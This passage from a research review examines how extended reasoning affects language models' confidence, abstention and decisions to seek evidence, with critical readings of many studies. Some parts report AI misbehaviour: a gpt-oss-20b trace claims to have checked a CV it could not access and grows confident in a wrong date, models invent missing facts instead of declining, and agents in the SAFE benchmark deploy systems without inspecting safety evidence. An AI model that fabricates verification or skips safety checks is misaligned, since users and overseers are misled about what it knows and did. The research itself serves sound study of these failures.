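The pattern on SimpleQA recurs in a larger study, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025). They gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions and no outside sources, and told 12 of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Longer reasoning improved accuracy little or not at all for most models. When reasoning grew more than eightfold on SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

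Nearly all of the new errors came from questions that the models had previously declined (95.0% for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA). In one gpt-oss-20b trace, the model first suggests that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then writes that it can check his CV, which it had no means of doing, and ends up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It is the closest example in these studies of reasoning taking the place of evidence, since the model treated an imagined check as support for its answer. But it is one example from a single model, and a trace may not show what caused the answer.

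Two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, instead made fewer errors with longer reasoning, again because their willingness to answer changed. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided at high effort became abstentions, and the rest became correct answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained at the low budget partly because its reasoning was cut off. With 256 tokens, it could run out of tokens while still trying to recall the fact, and it then replied that it did not know. With a larger budget, it finished its reasoning and gave a wrong answer. The disappearance of these abstentions therefore doesn't show that reasoning made the model less cautious.

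Zhao and colleagues also compared thinking with little or no thinking in six models. The table gives their SimpleQA results as percentages of all questions, with thinking off and then on. The last column is the percentage left after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
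| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

Thinking made three models decline more often and three less often. The Qwen3 models gave no more correct answers with thinking on, yet they declined many more questions, so reasoning seems to have helped them identify questions they could not answer. GPT-5 declined fewer questions but also made fewer errors, as we would expect if a rise in confidence were justified. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 declined fewer questions and made more errors. Claude's prompt also changed when thinking was on, with an added instruction to use all of its thinking tokens.

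Information theory explains why accuracy stays flat on many of these questions. Let $A$ be the correct answer to question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, $T_k$ the text it generates with budget $k$, and $\hat{R}$ its final answer. The text comes only from the model and the question, so

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;T_k\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. However long the reasoning, it can't contain more information about the fact than training left in the model. If training left none and there are $m$ equally likely candidates, the chance of error is at least $1 - \log 2/\log m$, which is 0.90 for 1,000 candidates. The result assumes that nothing in the question allows the model to infer the answer, so it applies to an obscure birthday but not to a logic puzzle. It also limits only accuracy.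 Whether a model responds to missing knowledge by guessing or by declining depends on the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. With the tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. This improvement would be surprising if the extra reasoning had made the model stop searching much too soon. However, the comparison measures only the quality of the answers, which could improve if the model used its search results better without searching more.

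Extra computation also has a different effect when the model uses it for separate attempts. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 15 answers from each of five models and kept the most common one. Every model gave wrong answers less often, mostly because the models declined to answer more often. This suggests that continuing a single line of thought may contribute to the additional guessing.

### The lock-in model and its data

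Hiremath and Hiremath propose a mechanism by which a single line of thought could raise confidence. In their lock-in model, the language model commits to a guess in the first few tokens of its reasoning. Each later token depends on the question, the guess and the text so far, so text that fits the guess is more likely than text that contradicts it. As supporting text accumulates, further support becomes even more likely. The language model then gives its confidence, which they assume is higher when more of the text agrees with the guess.

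The final answer is right only if the first guess was right, so longer reasoning raises confidence without changing accuracy. Suppose the first guess is right 60% of the time and the model initially states 60% confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If a long chain of reasoning raises its stated confidence to 90% on every question, its ECE becomes 0.30.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Hiremath and Hiremath assume the link between agreement and confidence rather than derive it from how language models work, and they acknowledge that real models can abandon a first guess. Taken strictly, the lock-in mechanism explains only a rise in confidence. To predict a U-shaped curve, where ECE falls and then rises, they add an early phase in which brief reasoning corrects superficial errors.

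They tested the prediction on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer directly, to reason for two or three sentences, to write a step-by-step solution, or to try several approaches and check its work. The last column below is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Implied mean confidence |
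|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.044 | 0.493 | 0.954 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.104 | 0.249 | 0.981 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.050 | 0.336 | 0.989 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.015 | 0.245 | 0.984 |

The reported expected calibration error (ECE) rises and then falls, the reverse of a U. It drops from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, where lock-in should do increasing damage under Hiremath and Hiremath's theory. They acknowledge the mismatch but call the behaviour partly consistent with their theory because calibration was worst at an intermediate budget.

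There is a more basic problem with these numbers. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the overall averages but not in the ECE, so

$$\text{ECE} \ge \left|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\right|.$$

A gap of 0.493 is incompatible with an ECE of 0.044 on the same responses, and the other three rows have the same inconsistency. Either the two columns describe different responses or at least one column contains a mistake.

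If the gaps are correct, they don't support lock-in either. Mean confidence was already 0.954 without reasoning, so it had little room to rise. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, accuracy rose much more than confidence, and overconfidence fell by half. Only the step from light to medium reasoning looks like lock-in, with lower accuracy and slightly higher confidence. But each budget had only roughly 40 to 50 usable responses, so a drop in accuracy of that size could easily be chance.

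The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 42% of responses contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence figure, and an unsure model may be more likely to omit the figure. The larger Llama-3.3-70B answered only without reasoning, so its results don't test the theory. Lock-in plausibly explains traces like the one from gpt-oss-20b, but this experiment gives little reason to think it is common.

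### Evidence that reasoning makes models less sure

Several results contradict the idea that reasoning generally inflates confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as models reasoned, and that Qwen3 was much better calibrated in thinking mode than when it reasoned step by step with thinking off. To test whether training explained the difference, the researchers showed ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's slow, exploratory thinking and prompted them to think the same way. Calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures. These models had no additional training, so the improvement must have come from the change in how they reasoned.

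The finding is compatible with the SimpleQA results. Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that always reasoned, while the Qwen3 comparison was between thinking on and off. Some reasoning may improve calibration, and more may then worsen it on questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. No study described so far tests that explanation directly.

Long reasoning also reduced confidence on problems with many solutions. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid course timetable under a set of constraints, or every subset of some numbers that added up to a target. The models then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this rating with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model had found. On the timetables, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures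 the gap between confidence and recall, was above 78% with short reasoning in every model family. Long reasoning reduced it by at least 18 percentage points, and models tended to be less confident when their reasoning chains were longer.

This ECE compares confidence with the completeness of a list, instead of with the chance that an answer is right, as ECE usually does. That makes it more relevant to stopping decisions in one respect, because confidence that a list is complete is a reason to stop adding to it. The models still stopped far too soon. In one test with long reasoning, Qwen3-8B found about 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 77%.

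For two of the three model families, Guan and colleagues compared different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, so differences in training could also have affected the result. Only Qwen3-8B used the same weights for short and long reasoning. The models could also find every solution by thinking alone, so the result can't show whether they would have recognized a need for outside information.

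Reasoning models also express more doubt in their traces. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, some of them trained for extended reasoning. Depending on the benchmark, the reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of traces, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of traces, compared with 3% to 15% for the others.

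The additional doubt seems to have indicated which problems were hard, but not which attempts at a problem had failed. Among the text-only models, traces that contained expressions of uncertainty were right 13.9 points less often than traces that did not. But when Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight traces from one thinking model on each of 250 maths problems, traces with and without such expressions were almost equally accurate.

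Thinking models were no more likely than other models to match their expressed certainty to the strength of their reasoning. On a set of maths problems, GPT-4o judged the match to be good in 66.1% of thinking models' traces and 67.9% of the other models' traces. Thinking models also did not identify missing information or the limits of their support much more often, which is the behaviour most likely to prompt a search. The labels for this behaviour are less reliable because other language models used as judges often disagreed about them. Overall, the traces suggest that training for extended reasoning greatly increases expressed doubt but does little to improve a model's ability to tell when doubt is warranted.

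### Declining to answer

A model's doubt affects the outcome only if the model acts on it, which it can do on a single question with no tools by abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some assume something false, and some leave out a necessary fact. In one example, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by pointing out what is missing. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that asks for the weight from one that only says "I don't know".

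Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average when they should have. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that this average comes from only two pairs of models. One pair was the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek R1 model built on Llama. The other was the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 32B and s1.1, a reasoning model built on Qwen. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions, the usual focus of such training.

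Training probably explains part of the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model released at several stages of training. Abstention got worse after the reinforcement learning stage in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones. Ravikumar illustrates the incentive with common benchmarks, where a random guess on a four-choice question earns 0.25 points on average and declining earns nothing. A model trained under such a scoring rule would learn to attempt every question, however long it reasons.

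Changing one model's token budget holds its training fixed. As s1.1's budget rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention did not improve on one set of maths problems with missing information and got worse on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but changing the effort level of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the models could decline some questions they would otherwise have answered.

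The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their traces but still ended with definite answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they graded the reasoning along with the final reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, investigated this gap in five open reasoning models. They used maths problems that lacked a condition or contained an impossible one, and the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. On their main dataset, the models abstained on between 17% and 54% of the unanswerable problems. On the rest, the models either invented what was missing or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

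Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had noticed the flaw by interrupting the failed runs at several points and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had reached the token limit, the model abstained correctly at one of these points. This gave the model many chances to say "I don't know", so the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Many explanations were correct, though the request revealed that something was wrong with the problem.

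A second test avoided that hint. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal activations. For most models, the probes were right more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning. This shows that the activations contained information about answerability, but not that the models used it, so the probes can't establish the title's claim that models "err knowingly".

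Liu and colleagues built a system that monitors a model's activations and steers it towards abstaining when they indicate that a problem is unanswerable. The system raised abstention by R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point.

Ending the reasoning early also increased abstention on unanswerable problems. Dynasor-CoT, an existing method for doing this, raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on these problems from 47.2% to 65.6%. Average token use fell from 4,411 to 1,710, and accuracy on answerable problems barely changed. Since the weights were the same, the additional reasoning must have prevented some abstentions. Part of the improvement probably came from runs that would otherwise have reached the token limit without giving an answer.

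### Replications on newer models

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that reasoning reduces abstention, with some important exceptions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the comparison between reasoning models and ordinary versions to six pairs. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, and they wrote long chains of thought on questions they should have declined. Rewarding efficient reasoning during training improved abstention, which suggests that some of this reasoning was counterproductive. As in the earlier comparison, the models in each pair were trained differently.

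*DeclineCraft* (2026) provides a better test because it gave the same unanswerable questions to 13 models with thinking switched on and off. Without retrieved documents, thinking lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 points, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by only 1.1 points. Because the drop occurred within the same models, it is strong evidence that the effect does not come only from differences in training.

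However, in 54.6% of the lost abstentions, the model denied the question's premise, for instance by claiming that an event had never happened. Such a denial is unsupported if the model can't know it's true, but it differs from inventing an answer. A score that only counted abstentions would treat both changes as the same loss of caution.

The pattern changed when the system retrieved documents once and gave them to the model. Thinking then raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average in the other seven. With thinking on, some models, mostly Qwen3 models, abstained on questions they had otherwise tried to answer, perhaps because they checked the documents more carefully and detected that the answer was missing. The effect of reasoning on abstention therefore depends on the model and on whether it has documents to work from.

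Results for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, are also mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot instructions they should have declined, such as fetching an object that was not there. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning level from none to high made it abstain less often. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), by contrast, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini correctly left code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

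### Why these designs cannot detect a direct effect on seeking

The strong form of the hypothesis concerns how often a model seeks evidence at a given level of confidence. In nearly all of these question-answering experiments, the model had no way to seek evidence, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning would change how often it used a search tool.

Abstention rates can't substitute for the missing measurement of how often a model seeks evidence. Suppose thinking makes a model attempt 14 more of every 100 questions it should decline. Given a search tool, it might look up all 14, because searching lets it keep trying while abstaining ends the attempt, or it might answer them from memory. Its abstention rate would be the same in both cases.

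These studies also can't separate a direct effect of longer reasoning on abstention from an effect through confidence. *DeclineCraft* varied thinking within the same models and recorded what they did, but it didn't hold confidence fixed. Mei and colleagues recorded confidence at several levels of reasoning effort but didn't ask the models to make a decision based on it. Liu and colleagues measured how confident models were in the reply "I don't know" and found lower confidence in runs that failed to abstain than in successful runs, but they didn't compare short reasoning with long. When models in AbstentionBench gave definite answers after expressing doubt in their reasoning traces, they may have disregarded their uncertainty, or they may have become more confident by the time they answered.

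The BrowseComp-Plus test did include a search tool, but its results give accuracy and errors without the model's confidence when it stopped searching. A model would count as having answered whether it stopped because it had found the answer or because its reasoning seemed sufficient.

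## Whether confidence controls the decision to seek evidence

If a model uses its confidence to decide whether to look something up, correcting its confidence should also correct how much evidence it seeks. Researchers have tested this by altering a model's confidence directly, and by training either its confidence or its decision about when to stop seeking evidence, then checking whether the other changed. Most of these studies held the amount of reasoning fixed, so they can show that confidence and evidence-seeking can change independently, but not that extended reasoning causes this.

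### Changing confidence directly

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. In the first phase, models had to pick one of four answers. The researchers measured confidence by taking the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer and rescaling it to match accuracy on other questions. In a separate pass, they also showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be right.

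In the second phase the models could also abstain, and GPT-4o did so on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase, when it could not abstain, predicted which questions it would abstain on. An increase in confidence of 0.1 reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or subject matter. But confidence was far from a complete explanation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 means perfect prediction.

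The third phase tested causation in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations on questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and on questions where the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations while the model answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any intervention, on 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence, and on 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

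A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. The first figure is questionable because its measure of confidence is nearly the same as the decision itself. The measure was the gain in probability for the best answer minus the gain for the abstention option, and Gemma abstained whenever the abstention option was the most probable choice. The added activations may also have carried a general inclination to abstain as well as confidence. The experiment shows that something closely tied to confidence controls abstention, but not how much of that control comes from the model's estimate of being right.

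In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise to reply "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. This makes abstaining resemble seeking evidence, although the researchers measured only the request. GPT-4o asked more often as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected its choice about as much as its confidence did. It didn't follow the rule exactly. At 80% confidence and a threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to ask as to answer, although the rule required it to answer. An instruction can therefore change a model's behaviour even when its confidence stays the same. Extended reasoning could in principle do the same, which would be a direct effect in the decomposition given earlier.

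The two measures of confidence were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, but each helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other. A study that matched short and long reasoning on only one measure could therefore mistake an effect that works through confidence for a direct effect of reasoning. The experiment can't show what reasoning does, because three of the four models could reply with at most three tokens.

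### Deciding whether to inspect when the probability is known

A model could also be told the right probability and give it little weight. Tafveez (2026) tested this in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* with a benchmark called SAFE. A model plays a professional who is about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It can inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and halting earns nothing. The prompt states how likely a problem is, how severe such problems have been in the past, and how many points the model loses by inspecting. If the model inspects, it sees the evidence and then decides whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem.

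| Model | Inspected overall | Chance of a problem 10% → 70% | Severity negligible → high | Inspection free → costs 60 points | Halted when the finding called for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | near 100% throughout | 85% → near 100% | 100% → 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 60% → 81% | 51% → 98% | 100% → 32% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 60% → 74% | 39% → near 100% | 100% → 33% | 93.8% |
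| o3 | 48.3% | 40% → 53% | 15% → 89% | 100% → 18% | 88.0% |

The stated probability changed inspection by at most 21 points, while severity and cost changed it far more. The cost figures come from a separate test of 50 scenarios. Tafveez chose some of these because models had seldom inspected in them, so the figures probably overstate the usual effect of cost. But cost also reduced inspection in the main benchmark. When Tafveez removed the cost from cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, the model inspected in at least 91% of them.

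The weak response to probability is less clearly a mistake than it looks. Suppose that a problem always makes the launch fail unless the model inspects and halts. With probability $p$ of a problem and an inspection cost of $c$, skipping has an expected score of $100(1-p) - 150p$ and inspecting has $100(1-p) - c$, so the model should inspect when

$$150p > c.$$

An inspection is then worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points when it is 70%. The numeric costs in SAFE were 0, 10, 30 and 60. A model that maximized its score would inspect at two of these four costs when the chance is 10% and at all four when it is 70%, so its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points. However, some of the problems were documentation errors with no effect on users. If only problems at the upper two of the four severity levels could make a launch fail, the average rise would be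 25 percentage points, not far above Sonnet's 21. o3 inspected slightly less at 70% than at 40%, which this calculation can't justify.

Other results show more plainly that the models were not simply weighing probabilities. In selected cases where a model had skipped the evidence, Tafveez changed the description of the evidence from scattered background records to a named report to look for. This changed the decision in 48% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, even though the stakes and the chance of a problem stayed the same. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% changed Sonnet's decision in 30% of its selected cases, although its explanation mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of them. Probability therefore seems to play a smaller role in the models' decisions than their explanations suggest.

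Tafveez also concludes that how readily a model inspects doesn't predict how cautious it is afterwards. Opus inspected most often but halted after 53.0% of its inspections, compared with 74.1% for Sonnet and 70.6% for o3. The comparison is misleading, because a model that inspects almost everything will have more trivial findings, after which it should proceed. When the finding warranted a halt, the models that inspected more were at least as likely to halt, as the table shows. Four models are too few to establish a relationship either way.

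SAFE gives models the probabilities in the prompt, so it tests whether they act on a number they have read rather than on their own confidence. It also tells them that evidence is available, so it can't show whether they would notice on their own that something was missing.

### Committing to an answer that no evidence supports

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models for the probability that a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a probability, search the web or decline. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% with two recent prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. From the first condition to the last, the average distance between the stated probability and 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

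Aggarwal infers that the models' beliefs did not change while their actions did. But a small change in confidence can produce a large change in behaviour if many cases lie close to a threshold. In another of his experiments, on cryptocurrency prices, the models also estimated their own predictive edge. As the number of indicators rose from zero to seven, this estimate rose from 2.0 to 14.1 and the share of questions they answered rose from 0% to 50%. Some kind of confidence evidently increased along with commitment, even though the probability they gave for a price rise stayed near 50%.

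Counting every answer as a failure may also be too strict, because a model that gives a 52% chance of a rise has expressed almost complete uncertainty. With the full panel, only 7.5% of responses were answers at least 15 points away from 50%. But when the models put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35.3% of the time. Despite the paper's title, the models were poorly calibrated and did not have sound probabilities to act on.

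The panel had nearly the same effect when its contents were false. In a separate set of cases, the models answered 37.6% of the time with a genuine panel, 36.8% when every figure came from another date, and 24.5% with a sparser display. The models could not detect the substitution, so a careful reader might also have responded equally to both panels. It is more informative to compare these cases with questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. The models answered almost all of those correctly, so they could read the panel.

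The effect also varied widely between models. In the cases with altered panels, three Claude models accounted for most of the average effect. Four other models never answered, though one of these mostly produced unreadable output. Another three answered nearly every time, whatever they saw.

Many of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench would become answerable if someone supplied a missing fact, but no search could settle Aggarwal's questions, because nobody can look up a future share price. Declining was therefore the right response, and Aggarwal counted a web search as a mistake, though not as a commitment. His experiment shows that displaying evidence can make models commit without a matching change in their stated probabilities, but not that they pass up evidence that would have helped.

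### Seeking evidence that cannot help

Other experiments found the opposite error, in which models keep seeking evidence even when they judge the results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents search a small collection of documents to answer questions that required two linked facts, with a limit of eight actions. In some runs the search tool failed and returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, the researchers asked a separate copy of the agent whether the result was useful.

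Agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered one of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the researchers made it answer at that point. Among the models tested without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence.

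Agents may stop more often after many useless results simply because they have taken more steps, so Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless, while in the other it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that kept track of its evidence should stop more often in the first group, but the open models stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often. Part of this gap could be sensible, since an agent with one useful result has more to base an answer on. However, a further analysis that accounted for earlier useful results found that additional useless results didn't make the smaller models more likely to stop.

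The agents might have kept searching because they believed the next search would succeed. To check, the researchers asked them to estimate their probability of success if they continued and if they answered at once. These questions come closer to the value of information than a single confidence rating does, because they compare the two available actions. Even when their own estimates favoured answering, the agents seldom did so. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such decision points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

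The basic instructions may explain some of the behaviour, since they left out the limit on actions and the fact that a missing answer would count as wrong. When the researchers added this information, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on the last action allowed. Doubling the limit to 16 roughly doubled their searches on a failing source without improving their results, so they were responding to the deadline rather than to what they had found. Zhang and colleagues got agents to stop based on the evidence by having the surrounding software remove the search tool after the agent judged five consecutive results useless. This raised the average success of all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

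You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, studied a similar error with known prices. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions or consulted an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, and consulting the expert carried a fixed fee and a waiting cost. If $z$ is the model's confidence in its own answer, $a$ the expert's accuracy, $c_0$ the fee and $w$ the waiting cost, the model should consult when

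$$z < a - c_0 - w.$$

With an expert who is right 80% of the time, no fee and a waiting penalty of 0.1 points, a model should ask whenever its confidence is below 70%. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that asked scored −0.5 even if the expert was right, while one that answered wrongly without asking scored 0, so it should never have asked, whatever its confidence. The seven models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. You et al. had chosen models that sometimes asked and sometimes did not when help was free, so these seven may be unusual. In a wider set of 46 models, however, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at the highest penalty.

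Confidence influenced these decisions. With no waiting cost, models asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions where they were least confident, and on 0% to 52.0% of those where they were most confident. The confidence estimates were also accurate, with an ECE between 0.018 and 0.059, after the researchers rescaled the models' token probabilities. But the models failed to use the rest of the formula, which included the expert's accuracy and the waiting cost. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests for free help by at least 42 percentage points in every model, but the largest increase was 5.6 points. Adding a small waiting cost made four models ask more often, by 12 to 14 points.

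Calibration and stopping are separate here, as in the earlier worked example, but this time the error leads to too much seeking. Weak arithmetic is part of the cause. In a version with numbers alone, the models chose the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 83.4% to 99.7% when the prompt supplied both expected scores. But arithmetic doesn't explain everything, because introducing a small penalty increased requests in the question-answering task even when the prompt stated the expected score from consulting.

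The researchers had switched reasoning off. Reasoning greatly improved Qwen3-8B's similar decisions in Ding and colleagues' box game, so it might remove many of these requests. If it did, a reasoning model would seek less evidence at the same confidence, as the strong form of the hypothesis predicts, and would make better decisions as a result.

### Training one and measuring the other

Training is another way to test whether calibration and stopping depend on each other. If poor calibration causes bad stopping decisions, training a model to be better calibrated should also improve its decisions about when to stop, and training it to stop at the right time might improve its calibration.

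CaRT, the method from Liu and colleagues, trains models to decide when to stop gathering information. One of its two tasks is a medical interview, in which the model reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides after each exchange whether the doctor knows enough. A separate model then makes the diagnosis. To create training examples, the researchers found exchanges that raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. They paired each conversation with a near-copy in which a different final exchange left the chance below 30%. The model had to learn to stop after the original and continue after the copy. Because the two conversations were equally long, the model couldn't succeed by relying on length. GPT-4o also wrote a short justification for each decision, and the model learned to produce one before deciding.

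The model trained with CaRT chose better stopping points than the untrained model, which rarely stopped, or a model trained on ordinary examples, which seemed to stop mainly because a conversation had run long. Liu and colleagues also trained versions that stated the probability of a correct diagnosis before deciding. This helped slightly when added to simpler training methods, but brought no significant gain when added to the full method. A model can therefore learn to stop well without being trained to state its confidence, though it may still have learned something equivalent to confidence. The researchers did not report calibration, so their experiment doesn't show whether better stopping improved it.

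You et al. fine-tuned three of their models to choose between answering and consulting the expert, using the models' original confidence to work out the better choice. Training reduced regret, the average number of points lost by choosing the worse action, by 59% to 87%. The expected calibration error (ECE) changed by between −0.020 and +0.034. This is good evidence that stopping decisions can improve while calibration stays almost the same. It doesn't show that calibration is unimportant, because the rescaled confidence was already accurate and had little room to improve. The trained models also became less consistent, more often making different choices in situations where consulting had the same expected score.

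In a task where smaller models could consult Qwen3-32B, the researchers used the expected-score formula to choose between the two candidate answers, instead of letting the model choose. The formula scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices. It did no better with a model's confidence on each question than with the model's overall accuracy. Most of the loss in that task therefore came from failing to compare the options, and more detailed information about confidence would not have recovered it.

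In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use tools to be better calibrated, after first showing that the tools themselves affect confidence. On questions from a search benchmark that every version of a small Qwen model got wrong, average confidence was 0.879 without tools and 0.948 after reinforcement learning with a search tool. On competition mathematics, training with a tool for running code instead reduced confidence in wrong answers from 0.968 to 0.868. The researchers suggest this is because a program can fail visibly, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. An agent's confidence when it stops is therefore partly a result of the evidence it has already sought, as well as a possible reason for stopping.

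They then rewarded search agents for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. One version used the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}])^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $\lambda$ sets how much calibration matters. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, which is also what a correct answer earns with zero confidence. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by answering badly and admitting it. To remove this loophole, the researchers designed a "margin" reward under which every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and includes an existing method that penalizes excessive searching.

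| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B ECE | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 45.7% | 0.452 |
| Correct answers, with a penalty for searches | 43.4% | 0.479 | 36.3% | 0.543 |
| Calibration, $\lambda = 1$ | 22.3% | 0.091 | 28.5% | 0.115 |
| Calibration, with margin | 45.5% | 0.303 | 45.5% | 0.272 |

The margin reward greatly improved calibration with little change in accuracy, and on another dataset it reduced the ECE by as much as 68%. With $\lambda = 1$, the ECE was lower still, but Qwen2.5-3B answered only about half as many questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues did not report how many searches the agents made, so we can't tell from their results whether better calibration led to better decisions about when to stop searching. The reward also didn't encourage such decisions directly, because the agent gave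 its confidence with its final answer, after it had finished searching.

The penalty for searching tests the reverse effect, whether training a model's evidence-seeking changes its calibration. The penalty slightly improved calibration in the older, smaller model but worsened it in the newer one, whose accuracy also fell by 9 points. Changing how readily a model searches therefore doesn't reliably affect its calibration.

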